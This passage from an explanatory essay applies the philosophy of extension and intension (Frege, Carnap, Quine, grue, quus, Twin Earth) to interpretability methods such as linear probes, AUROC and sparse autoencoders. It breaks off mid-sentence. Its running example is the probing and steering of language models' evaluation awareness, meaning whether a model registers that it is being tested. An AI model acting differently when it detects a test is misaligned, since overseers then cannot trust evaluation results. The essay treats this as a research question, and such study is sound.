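# Defining Concepts by Examples or by Rules in Neural Network Interpretability

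## Extension, intension and the concepts attributed to neural networks

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network, as well as what comes out of it. In much of this work, researchers attribute concepts to networks, reporting, for example, that a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, represents truth, deception, or the fact that someone is testing it. Any such report depends on what counts as a case of the concept. There are two old ways to settle that, which are to give the cases or to give a rule or description that determines them. Logicians call the cases the concept's extension and the rule or description its intension.

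The choice has practical consequences. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to separate "test" prompts from "real use" prompts. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input instead of its text. Given a random pair with one prompt of each sort, this probe ranked the two correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 52% for a random probe and 58% for prompt length alone.

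The researchers may have found a representation of being tested, or one of the rigid benchmark layout that test prompts tend to share. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, argues that probes of this kind mostly track the layout. On the prompts that researchers usually compare, "is a test" and "looks like a benchmark" cover nearly the same cases, so a good score does not show which one the probe tracks.

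### Lists, conditions and examples

The extension of a concept is the set of things to which it applies, and its intension is what determines that set. In a standard example from philosophy, "human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same creatures among those that actually exist, but an explanation of what a human is would not mention feathers. Concepts that cover the same cases are coextensive. Calling two concepts coextensive requires stating a domain, because they may agree on everything in one collection and disagree outside it.

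An extensional definition lists every case of a concept, while an intensional definition states the condition for membership, as a dictionary does. Listing every case is feasible only when the list is short and closed, which is uncommon outside mathematics. In *Extensions and Intensions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes on AI and reasoning, had to contrive an example by coining the word "huragaloni". He took as the concept all the sentences containing the word that he had published by 4 February 2008. The only one was the sentence that introduced the word.

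An ostensive definition gives some examples and relies on the learner to generalise from them. To explain "red", one might point to a stop sign, a red shirt and some blood, then point to the sky and say "no". Yudkowsky classed this as extensional definition. A later commenter corrected the term, because pointing to a few red things leaves out all the others.

One extension can have several intensions. For example, we can test whether a positive whole number is divisible by 6 by dividing it by 6 and seeing whether anything is left over. We can also check whether its last digit is even and the sum of its digits is divisible by 3. The number 414 passes both tests, since it is exactly 6 times 69, its last digit is 4, and its digits add up to 9. The number 422 fails both, since dividing it by 6 leaves 2 and its digits add up to 8. The tests always agree because a number is divisible by 6 exactly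 when it is divisible by both 2 and 3, and the digit test checks for both. But the steps differ, and a person could carry out the digit test without ever having learned to divide by 6.

Suppose the digit test is changed slightly, so that the digits must add up to 3, 6 or 9. The altered test gives the right answer for every number from 1 to 47 but fails at 48, whose digits add up to 12. It is therefore coextensive with divisibility by 6 on the domain from 1 to 47 but not on the positive whole numbers, and even checking every number below 48 would not reveal the difference.

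### From Frege to Carnap

The distinction is older than its present names. The Port-Royal Logic used "comprehension" and "denotation", and John Stuart Mill used "connotation" and "denotation". The modern discussion starts with an 1892 paper by the German logician Gottlob Frege. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* presents Frege's puzzle as one about equality. Both "the morning star" and "the evening star" designate Venus, yet "The morning star is the morning star" is trivial, while "The morning star is the evening star" states an astronomical fact. Frege concluded that an expression has a reference, the thing it designates, and a sense, which reflects the way the expression presents that thing.

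Whether a sentence is true usually depends only on what its terms refer to. For example, replacing "the morning star" with "Venus" in a true sentence about what is visible near sunrise leaves it true. But the same replacement after "George knows that" can make a true sentence false, because George may know the fact under one name and not the other. Claims about what a network represents seem to behave like claims about what George knows. Even if "test prompt" and "prompt in benchmark layout" happen to cover the same cases, a model that represents one may not represent the other.

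Frege gave no formal theory of sense. Rudolf Carnap supplied one in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), using the terms "intension" and "extension". He considered complete descriptions of possible states of the world, each of which settles every atomic sentence of a language as true or false. A predicate P has an extension in each state w, written I_P(w), which is the set of things P applies to in that state. For "human" (H) and "featherless biped" (F), I_H(w) = I_F(w) when w is the actual state. The two predicates would have the same intension only if this equation held in every state, and it does not, since there could have been featherless bipeds that were not human.

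Later logicians replaced Carnap's state-descriptions with possible worlds and treated an intension as a function that takes a world and returns an extension. David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics*, traced the idea of intensions as "extension-determining functions" to Carnap.

This yields a graded standard for definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. A stricter standard also requires the definition to give the term the right sense. On a widely held view, "Water is H2O" has no possible counterexamples, but it does not give the sense of "water", since people used the word competently long before anyone knew chemistry. For a neural network, the nearest equivalent to Carnap's range of possible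 states is the range of possible inputs, most of which no researcher has tried.

Carnap's functions cannot distinguish between procedures that always give the same result. The two tests for divisibility by 6 agree in every possible world, so they have the same intension on his account, even though they use different steps. The logician Yiannis Moschovakis proposed a finer account, in which the sense of an expression is an algorithm that computes its reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two definitions of the even numbers. In the first, a number is even if it is zero or comes directly after an odd number, and odd if it comes directly after an even number. In the second, which does not use the term "odd", a number is even if it is zero or comes directly after a number that is not even. Both definitions cover the same numbers, but their computations have different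 structures, so for Moschovakis they have different senses.

### Sample, extension, description and procedure

The word "intension" therefore has two readings. It can mean a description in words of what falls under the concept, or a procedure, the computation that determines whether a given case does. A passage by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, which Yudkowsky quotes, illustrates the difference. A chemistry textbook may describe lithium as the element whose atomic weight is very nearly 7. Peirce preferred to explain how to obtain it, including which minerals to look for, what colour they should give a flame, and how to treat them with acid and electric current until a globule of metal appears that floats on gasoline.

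Machine learning has its own versions of extension and intension. *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (2021) defines a concept by description, as a conjunction of properties that each fix a value on some dimension, such as colour or shape. The description omits dimensions that do not matter, so "red square" fixes colour and shape but not size. The concept's extension is the set of instances to which it applies.

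Yudkowsky took the procedural side in the 2008 essay, which treats the actual intension of a person's "tiger" concept as the neural pattern that sorts visual signals into tigers and everything else, and its extension as everything the person calls a tiger. The online encyclopaedia Arbital applies this to AI in its entry *Intension vs. extension*. There, the intension is the code or statistical pattern that runs to determine membership, and the extension is the set of things it accepts. For a network trained to recognise cat photos, the intension is the network itself, including its weights and its rules for passing numbers from layer to layer. The extension will include many cat photos, but it will almost certainly miss others and include some pictures without cats. The verbal description "cat detector" is therefore only roughly true of what the network accepts.

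Four different things are in play by now, and an experiment on a network can involve all of them.

| | Divisible by 6 | Test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled sample | 6, 12 and 30 marked "yes"; 7, 8 and 15 marked "no" | Some hundreds of prompts marked "test" or "real use" |
| Extension | 6, 12, 18, 24 and so on without end | Every possible prompt that counts as a test |
| Description | "A whole number that 6 divides without remainder" | "A prompt whose purpose is to measure the model" |
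| Procedure | Long division, or the digit test | The probe's arithmetic, or whatever the model itself computes |

Confusion arises when evidence about one of these is mistaken for evidence about another. A high score on the labelled sample does not show which other prompts the probe would accept, and the set it does accept may differ from the set that fits the description. In the case of the test prompt, the probe has one procedure and the model, if it draws the distinction at all, has its own. The two procedures could sort every prompt the same way and still work differently, as the two divisibility tests do.

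A concept may also lack a description. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is identifiable across contexts and need not correspond to anything humans have a word for. Such a concept would have an extension and a procedure somewhere in the network, but no sentence describing it.

### The working vocabulary of interpretability

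A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the network computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, called the activation. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its contribution to a running total called the residual stream, and researchers usually record this total.

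An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is a vector in that space. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a direction from sixteen pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt addresses the model as a real user would and the other as an AI evaluator would. They subtracted the evaluator activation from the user activation in each pair, averaged the sixteen differences and scaled the result to length one, which gave the direction v. To score a new prompt x, they multiplied each number in its activation a(x) by the corresponding number in v and added the products: s(x) = a(x) · v.

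Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the user prompts averaged (1, 4) and the evaluator prompts (1, 2). The difference is (0, 2), which scales to (0, 1). A new prompt with activation (7, 3.5) then scores 3.5, because its first number is multiplied by 0.

Researchers can also intervene causally by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model produces text and observing how the output changes. Both uses assume that the network encodes the concept along a straight line. Barez and colleagues consider this assumption a useful approximation that holds in some settings but has well-documented exceptions.

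A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label, while the model stays fixed. The simplest kind consists of a direction and a threshold, and separates prompts that score above the threshold from the rest. Nguyen and colleagues built such a probe from averaged differences. Devbunova fitted the weights by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no label.

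Researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare probes without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for test prompts gives three test prompts scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two real-use prompts scores of 0.5 and 0.1. There are six pairs of a test prompt and a real-use prompt, and the test prompt scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. Because the calculation uses only scores and labels, two properties that label the prompts identically would give a probe the same AUROC, even if the properties differ in meaning.

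A feature is a unit of a network's representation that someone interprets as standing for something. Individual neurons, each one entry in the list of numbers, often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor candidates for such units. Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly, for a structure in the space of activations that both predicts a concept and affects its expression in the model's behaviour. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) uses it more loosely, for activation patterns that one can interpret, without requiring that they have a causal effect.

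Sparse autoencoders are used to find features without choosing the concepts in advance. An ordinary autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that in a sparse autoencoder, the middle layer is much wider than the layers of the model under study. A penalty on using many of its units at once keeps the task from being trivial. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the model's activation, z the list of values in the middle layer and D(z) the reconstruction. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the penalty, which adds up the absolute values in z and weights the sum by λ.

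Each unit of the middle layer has its own direction in the model's activation space, so researchers can use a unit both to read the model's activations and to change them. In 2024, researchers found a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude. When they pushed the activations in its direction, Claude kept talking about the bridge and even said it was the bridge. The training used no label for bridges, and people named the unit afterwards based on what they saw it do.

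Researchers label prompts before training a probe, and the labels nearly always define the concept ostensively, through examples, since nobody lists every possible test prompt. Heidari and colleagues specified the concept for their probe with sixteen pairs of prompts, calibrated it on 400 more and evaluated it on samples of 200, whose test questions came from a benchmark absent from the calibration set. All these prompts together are still a tiny fraction of what people might type.

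The same holds where the wording suggests a complete list. Some researchers who study circuits (the parts of a network that together produce some behaviour) define a capability as "a dataset of queries that exercise it", in the words of Barez and colleagues. A circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. Read literally, this is an extensional definition, and the capability covers only the queries in the dataset. If the researchers mean the capability to cover other queries too, such as comparisons of numbers that nobody wrote down, then the dataset is a set of examples and something has to generalise from them.

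How an ostensive definition generalises depends partly on what the learner can perceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speaker who names "the insect on that branch" Charlie. There may be many insects on the branch, but if the speaker can see only one, the name refers to that one. A probe is similarly limited because it receives only the activations of one model, typically at one layer, and a linear probe can use only differences that lie along a direction.

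## Why neither examples nor descriptions settle a concept by themselves

Someone who learns a concept from examples has to extend it to new cases, and someone who learns it from a description has to decide how the words apply to cases the description doesn't mention. Both can make mistakes that are consistent with everything the teacher gave them. Philosophers have long collected such mistakes, partly because each one tests some theory of what a concept is. A few are deliberately absurd. Nobody worries about making these mistakes in practice, but it is hard to say what rules them out.

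### Hearts, kidneys and triangles

A concept must involve more than its extension, the set of things it covers. The stock example comes from Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), which describes the terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" as "perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning". Even if the two terms cover the same animals, they express different concepts, because hearts pump blood and kidneys filter it, and a person could know that an animal has a heart without having any opinion about its kidneys.

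The "perhaps" is needed because a patient who has lost both kidneys and lives on dialysis still has a heart, so the example holds at best for types of animal, not for individuals. A defender of extensions can reply that if the domain includes every possible creature as well as every actual one, some animals in it will have a heart but no kidneys, and the two terms will have different extensions. This was Carnap's solution, and it fully resolves the heart and kidney example.

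Examples of closed figures cannot distinguish "triangular" from "trilateral", just as examples of numbers could not distinguish the two tests for divisibility by 6. A triangular figure has three angles and a trilateral one has three sides, and any closed figure with straight sides has as many angles as sides. Yet a child could count a figure's corners without thinking about its sides. One reply is that the two words describe a single property, just as 6 + 1 and 8 − 1 describe one number. That may be right about the property, but the descriptions and the procedures for checking them still differ.

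A machine that identifies triangles by counting sides can agree with one that counts angles on every closed figure they are shown, yet disagree with it on an open one. Three straight lines joined end to end in a Z have three sides but only two angles, so the first machine would accept the Z and the second would reject it.

Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, makes the role of the domain explicit. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, uses it to model the classical view that we form concepts by abstracting from individuals. The analysis starts from a table with objects as rows and properties as columns. A concept is a set of objects paired with a set of properties, where the properties are exactly those that all the objects share and the objects are exactly those that have all the properties.

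A table might have rows for a dog, a trout and an oak, and columns for "alive", "has a heart" and "has a kidney". Only the dog and the trout have hearts. Both are also alive and have kidneys, so the concept is the pair of {dog, trout} and {alive, has a heart, has a kidney}. The table contains no separate concept of having a heart, and will not until somebody adds a row for a creature with a heart and no kidney.

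### Quine's distrust of intensions

Quine did not think we need meanings in addition to extensions. Sets have a clear test for identity, since two sets are the same when they have the same members. He could find no such test for meanings, and complained that it is unclear "when we have two and when we have one".

Quine considered several ways of supplying the test, including an appeal to definitions. A dictionary definition reports a sameness of meaning but cannot explain it, since a dictionary defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" because its compiler noticed that people already use the two expressions alike. The exception among definitions is one that introduces a new abbreviation, which means what its inventor says it means.

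We could also call two terms synonymous if swapping them never makes a true sentence false. In a language that only describes how things are, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pass this test if they cover the same animals. They fail only if the language has a word like "necessarily". "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart" is true, but it becomes false if we replace the last word with "kidney". However, "necessarily" has to mean something like "true because of what the words mean", which relies on the sameness of meaning we were trying to explain, so Quine considered the argument close to circular.

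Quine also described a kind of definition, which Carnap called explication, that improves on ordinary usage instead of reporting it. An explication has to preserve the clear cases and may sharpen the rest. Two explications can therefore be equally good on the clear cases and "diverge elsewhere". For example, for most of history it made no practical difference whether doctors defined death by the permanent end of the heartbeat or by the permanent end of brain function. Then ventilators allowed a patient's heart to keep beating after the brain had stopped, and doctors had to choose between two definitions that fit the earlier cases equally well.

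The best-known reply to Quine came from Paul Grice and Peter Strawson in 1956. They argued that people who have learned to call some sentences true by meaning classify new sentences in much the same way, which would be strange if they were not responding to a real difference. They also argued that many respectable notions can't be defined without using related notions. This second point seems a fair answer to the charge of circularity. The reply does less to meet the demand for a test, since people may agree on "bachelor" and still have no way to settle a disputed case. Quine himself allowed that, for most purposes, agreement in extension is as close to synonymy as we need.

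### Grue

In the pairs so far, both concepts have been sensible, but in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) Nelson Goodman paired "green" with a concept that is not. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. No object has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue, so by the usual reasoning from observed cases to new ones, the evidence supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But these generalizations conflict for an emerald that a miner first digs up in 2101, which should be green according to the first and blue according to the second.

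The obvious complaint is that "grue" mentions a date and "green" does not. Goodman's answer uses a companion term, "bleen", which reverses the colours:

- Grue: green and observed before t, or blue and not observed before t.
- Bleen: blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t.
- Green: grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t.
- Blue: bleen and observed before t, or grue and not observed before t.

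For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the last two lines are the ones that mention a date. Broadview Press' *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (2011) concludes that whether a predicate looks illegitimate depends on which predicates one starts with.

The symmetry between "green" and "grue" is not complete. A person can tell a green stone from a blue one by looking at it, but to tell whether a stone is grue, they also need to know its history. This difference depends on human perception. A learner with other senses might find "grue" easier to apply, and the evidence about emeralds does not favour either learner.

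Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. He held that "green" is the right category because people have made a great many predictions with it and hardly any with "grue". *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this solution is inadequate. One worry is that a record of past predictions explains why we prefer "green" but gives no reason to expect that emeralds will turn out to be green rather than grue.

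Otsuka looks at the same problem geometrically. If we treat objects as points in a space whose dimensions are their properties, a concept is a region of that space, and grue is a region made of separate patches. Peter Gärdenfors, whom Otsuka cites on this point, has proposed that natural concepts occupy convex regions, in which anything lying between two members is also a member. Grue fails this condition because a green stone first observed just before t and a deep blue one first observed long after t are both grue, but some of the stones between them are green and first observed after t, so they are not grue. The condition gives the right result as long as the dimensions are hue and date, but if they were grue and bleen, green would be the region made of separate patches.

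### Plus and quus

With grue, there is at least a fact about what the next emerald will look like. Saul Kripke, in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, constructed a case in which even the learner's own meaning is in doubt. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, sets out the function at its centre, "quus", as follows:

x ⊕ y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose you have never added 57 or any larger number. Then every sum you have worked fits both functions. For example, 12 and 30 give 42 under either, and 56 and 56 give 112. You could have worked all 57 × 57 = 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56 without distinguishing plus from quus. Now someone asks for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic asks how you know that you always meant plus by "+". If you had meant quus, the answer that fits your past meaning would be 5.

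The sceptic accepts the arithmetic but asks what fact about you, up to now, made it the case that you meant addition and not quus. Your past answers cannot be that fact, because in Kripke's words you gave yourself "only a finite number of examples". Working larger sums rules out some versions of quus, but there is always another that departs from addition just above the largest number you have used. Verheggen notes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that the problem applies to all linguistic expressions, not only mathematical ones.

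Even if you learned addition from a rule and not just from answers, the sceptic can reinterpret the rule. Suppose the rule was to count out x marbles, count out y more, and then count the whole heap. You have applied the word "count" only finitely many times, so it might mean "quount", which is to count in the usual way unless one of the smaller heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Any rule offered to interpret the first one consists of more words, which the sceptic can reinterpret too.

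Another reply is that you meant plus because you were disposed to answer 125 if anyone had asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three objections. Dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before dying. People also make systematic errors, and someone who regularly forgets to carry still means addition and gets it wrong. Finally, a disposition determines what you will answer, not what you ought to answer if you mean plus.

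Someone who explains meaning by dispositions can appeal to what you would say if you had unlimited memory and made no mistakes. But it is hard to say which answers are mistakes without already knowing that you mean addition. One could instead treat meaning addition as a basic state that needs no analysis. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain how a finite mind gets into that state.

Kripke's solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, stops looking for such a fact and appeals to the community instead. We say that someone means addition when their answers agree with ours often enough. This describes our practice fairly well. But the community has also worked only a finite number of sums. Wright (1984) held that it is ultimately in no better position than an isolated individual with respect to objective meaning.

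### A horse, or a cow on a dark night

A concept may get its content from its causes in the world, regardless of what the person who has it could say about it. On the simplest version of this theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, showed that this version can't account for mistakes. Suppose horses regularly produce a state H in someone's head, and on dark nights an occasional cow produces it too. We would like to say the person mistook the cow for a horse. But if H represents whatever causes it, then H represents "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person was right about the cow.

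Fodor's argument works the same way for any concept. Philosophers call it the disjunction problem, after the term for a statement that joins alternatives with "or". Better data will not solve it. For example, H might occur 100 times, 95 times because of a horse and 5 times because of a cow in the dark. It is then correct 95 times if it means "horse", but 100 times if it means "horse or cow on a dark night". Anyone who assigns H the content that correlates best with it will always choose the disjunction and never find an error.

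In 1981 Fred Dretske answered that only the learning period fixes what H means. A teacher makes sure that the learner meets clear cases of horses, and the resulting correlation between horses and H gives H its meaning. If a cow produces H later, that is a mistake. Fodor objected, among other things, that nobody can say when learning ends. His main objection was that a cow seen on a dark night during the lessons would also have produced H. The training therefore linked H to the disjunction "horse or cow on a dark night", even though the teacher never showed the learner such a cow. Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected the learner. But then the meaning of H depends on the teacher's intention to teach "horse", and an intention already has the sort of content that the theory was meant to explain.

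Functions can provide a standard of error without a teacher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with a column of mercury, whose height depends on both temperature and pressure. The column can serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, and its function determines which it measures and therefore when its reading is wrong. Ruth Millikan and others looked to natural selection for functions that do not depend on anyone's intentions. For example, some rabbits might have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. If these rabbits survive more often, the neurons spread, and their function is to register dogs. Firing at a fox is then an error.

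Selection may not be so precise, because neurons that respond to anything that looks like a dog would have saved the same rabbits. Millikan and Karen Neander answered that dogs explain the survival, since dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes do not. Nicholas Agar took this reasoning further and argued that "predator" seems to explain the survival better than "dog". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a similar dispute over whether a frog's visual system has the function of locating flies or small black dots, which are usually flies in a frog's surroundings.

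In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian concludes that facts about function become imprecise exactly where they are needed to solve the disjunction problem. He adds that even a mind that is working perfectly has thoughts about things that aren't present, as when thinking about horses leads someone to think about cows.

The Swampman problem, discussed in Artiga (2012), is also an objection to relying on history at all. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical copy of a living person. The copy behaves exactly as the person would, but it has no ancestors and no education, so on a purely historical theory it has no functions and no concepts. Some philosophers accept this result. To others it suggests that concepts depend on how the creature would respond now, which reopens the question of which responses are errors.

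Fodor later proposed his own solution, asymmetric dependence. Cows produce H only because horses do, since the person mistakes them for horses. If horses stopped producing H, cows would stop too, but the person could learn to recognise cows in the dark and still respond to horses. The link from horses is therefore more basic, and it fixes the meaning. In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins objects with the example of shrews that cause thoughts of mice because they look like mice. One way to break the link from shrews is for that look to stop prompting the thought, but this also breaks the link from mice. The dependence is asymmetric only if the two links are broken in different ways. Things that nobody can tell apart raise the same difficulty, since whatever stops one from producing the thought also stops the other.

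According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, there is no generally accepted way to separate the causes that fix content from other causes. Separating them might still not settle the content. One contributor to *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a discussion among philosophers of mind, points out that wherever there is a cow, there is also a temporary stage of a cow and a set of undetached cow parts, and the causal relations hold for these too.

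### What descriptions leave out

A written description would avoid much of this if it stated the condition correctly. According to an ancient story, Plato defined a human being as a featherless biped, until Diogenes the Cynic plucked a chicken and brought it into the school. The Academy then added "with broad flat nails", which excludes the chicken, but only because someone had thought of that case. A description that fits every case considered so far can still fail on a new one, just as a rule that fits a finite sample can.

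Wittgenstein doubted that every concept has a correct description. His example was "game". Otsuka's modern list includes football, Go and Tetris, and it is hard to name a feature that all games share and nothing else has. Wittgenstein suggested that family resemblance connects them. Each game resembles some of the others in some way, but two games that resemble a third may not resemble each other, just as a child may look like a grandfather and a grandmother who look nothing alike.

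Bernard Suits took up the challenge in 1978 by defining game-playing as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but accepts rules that forbid it. The definition covers a surprising number of games, and it shows that failing to think of a common condition is weak evidence that there is none. It fits poorly with children's games that have no goal, and anyone defending it must either stretch the meaning of "obstacle" or deny that these are games.

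Experiments in the 1970s suggested that people seldom use such conditions when they sort things. Eleanor Rosch found that people readily grade the members of a category, and consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. She and Carolyn Mervis also asked people to list the attributes of items in categories such as fruit and furniture. People rated as most typical the items that shared the most attributes with the rest of their category. People also classify less typical items more slowly and less reliably, as in Otsuka's example of an eel compared with a trout. These differences are difficult to explain if everything that meets the definition belongs equally.

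According to prototype theory, which grew out of this work, people compare a new object with the average of the instances they know. Otsuka writes the distance between objects a and b as the sum over all properties i of wᵢ · |xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(b)|, where xᵢ is an object's value for property i and wᵢ is the importance of that property. Suppose 90% of the known birds fly and all have feathers, while 5% of the known mammals fly and none have feathers. If flying and having feathers are the two properties, the prototypes are (0.9, 1) for birds and (0.05, 0) for mammals, and a bat is (1, 0). With both weights set to 1, the bat's distance is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 from the bird prototype and 0.95 from the mammal prototype, so it counts as a mammal. If flying has a weight of 2, the distances become 1.2 and 1.9, and the bat counts as a bird. The averages came from the examples, but the weights and the choice of properties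 did not.

Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people also rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, such as 3 over 447, even though they know the exact definition of "odd number". So graded judgements do not prove that a concept lacks a strict condition. They may reflect how quickly an example comes to mind, while the condition still determines membership.

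Even an accurate definition helps only a reader who understands its words. *Extensions and Intensions* borrows Stevan Harnad's comparison of defining words by words to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. If a dictionary has 50,000 entries, each defined only by other entries, a reader who looks up a word, then a word from its definition, and so on, will return to an entry they have already seen within 50,000 steps.

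The usual answer is that some words get their meaning through perception or action, but this means relying on pointing again. Yudkowsky notes that a person who points at one tiger and says "tiger" may convey "dangerous animal" or "yellow thing", while the description "dangerous yellow-black striped animal" may bring giant hornets to mind. He advises using examples and descriptions together, so that each rules out some misreadings of the other.

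### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that, for some concepts, even the best description a person could have in mind does not determine what the concept applies to. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is like ours except that its rivers and lakes contain, instead of H2O, a liquid whose complicated chemical formula he abbreviated as XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, a speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth would both have described "water" as the clear liquid that falls as rain and quenches thirst. But according to Putnam, the Earth speaker's word applied to H2O and his double's to XYZ. Since everything in the two men's heads was alike and their words still applied to different liquids, Putnam concluded that what is in a speaker's head does not determine what the word applies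 to.

In Putnam's view, what a word refers to depends partly on samples. "Water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the samples around us, and what counts as the same liquid depends on its hidden structure, which speakers may not know. Reference also depends on other people. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because experts could tell the two apart.

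Not everyone accepts the verdict on 1750. Segal (2009), in *Keep making sense*, argues that the content of general concepts is narrow, meaning that it depends only on the thinker. Someone with this view can say that both speakers had the same concept, which covered any liquid of that description. Dretske reached a similar conclusion about a planet with both liquids. He held that if a person there learns "water" from samples of XYZ alone, the concept still covers both, because H2O would have prompted the same response. Two philosophers can therefore agree about all the samples and disagree about the extension, because one gives more weight to the samples' hidden nature and the other to the learner's ability to tell things apart.

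### Natural kinds, simplicity and finite data

Putnam's samples determine an extension because liquids already fall into natural kinds. The same idea suggests an answer to most of the puzzles above. Green things resemble each other in a way that grue things do not, and horses form a species that excludes poorly lit cows. David Lewis generalised this in the 1980s. He argued that some properties are more natural than others, and that the correct interpretation of a speaker is the most natural one that fits their usage. On this view, you meant plus because plus is a more natural function than quus, whatever justification you could have given.

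The proposal works best when the examples fit exactly one natural kind. The stones people called jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and the word "jade" continued to cover both. Games don't form a natural kind at all. It is also uncertain how much the restriction to natural kinds achieves by itself. Robert Rupert relied on it to block the disjunction problem in his causal theory, but Adams and Aizawa (2017), in *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, doubt that the restriction is what blocks the problem.

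A learner who knows nothing about natural kinds can still prefer the simplest rule that fits. Otsuka argues on statistical grounds that the more closely we fit our concepts to the data we have, the more likely we are to overfit, capturing accidents of the sample and predicting new cases badly. But a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to state it, just as the need for a date in defining "grue" did. If we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program for a rule, changing the programming language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can easily exceed the difference in length between a program for plus and one for quus. Kripke also objected that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but his sceptic denies that there is any fact about what you meant.

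Otsuka describes two further mathematical models that give a concept more structure than a list of members or an average. In the functional model, a concept is a law that restricts how features can combine. For example, the way an animal breathes has to suit the way it moves. A machine-learning counterpart is the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into points and adds a little noise, so that neighbouring points yield similar images. If the network is trained on faces, moving along a path between two points can gradually change a face with glasses into one without, passing through possible faces rather than arbitrary mixtures.

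In the invariance model, a concept consists of the changes that leave it intact. A representation φ of an object x is invariant under a change g, such as a shift in viewpoint, when φ(g(x)) = φ(x). Convolutional neural networks have this property for position, and can recognise a face wherever it appears in a picture. A related property, equivariance, requires the representation to change in a corresponding way when the object changes.

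These conditions exclude the odd concepts. Changing the date when someone first observes a green stone leaves it green but can stop it from being grue. Raising one number in a sum by 1 should raise the answer by 1, but quus breaks this rule because 56 ⊕ 1 is 57 and 57 ⊕ 1 is 5. Still, someone has to decide which changes should make no difference. The engineer who builds a convolutional network makes that decision about position before training, and a sceptic about addition will ask why the rule must hold beyond 56.

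The puzzles differ in the sort of evidence that would resolve them.

| Rival concepts | What would separate them |
|---|---|
| Creature with a heart, creature with a kidney | One animal with a heart and no kidney |
| Triangular, trilateral | No closed figure; an open figure, or a look at the procedure |
| Green, grue | An emerald first observed after t |
| Plus, quus | A sum with a number of 57 or more, after which a new rival starts higher up |
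| Horse, horse or cow on a dark night | A standard of error from outside the record of causes |
| Earth's "water", Twin Earth's "water" | Chemical analysis of the samples |

A finite set of examples can exclude any particular rival to the intended concept if someone thinks of that rival and finds a case on which the two disagree, but it cannot exclude all rivals at once. A longer description does not remove this limit, because people have also applied its words to only finitely many cases. In practice, the learner's makeup narrows the choice, including what it can perceive, which properties it weighs most and which changes it ignores. Two learners who differ in these respects can form different concepts from the same examples and description.

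## Defining a concept by labelled examples: probes, concept vectors and overlap scores

Most searches for a concept in a neural network begin with labelled examples. Researchers usually label them with a description in mind, but the fitting algorithm receives only the labelled examples. How the concept extends to other inputs therefore depends on the sample and the fitting method.

### Fitting a probe

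Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes in 2016 as a way to follow information through the layers of a network. Fitting one takes four steps:

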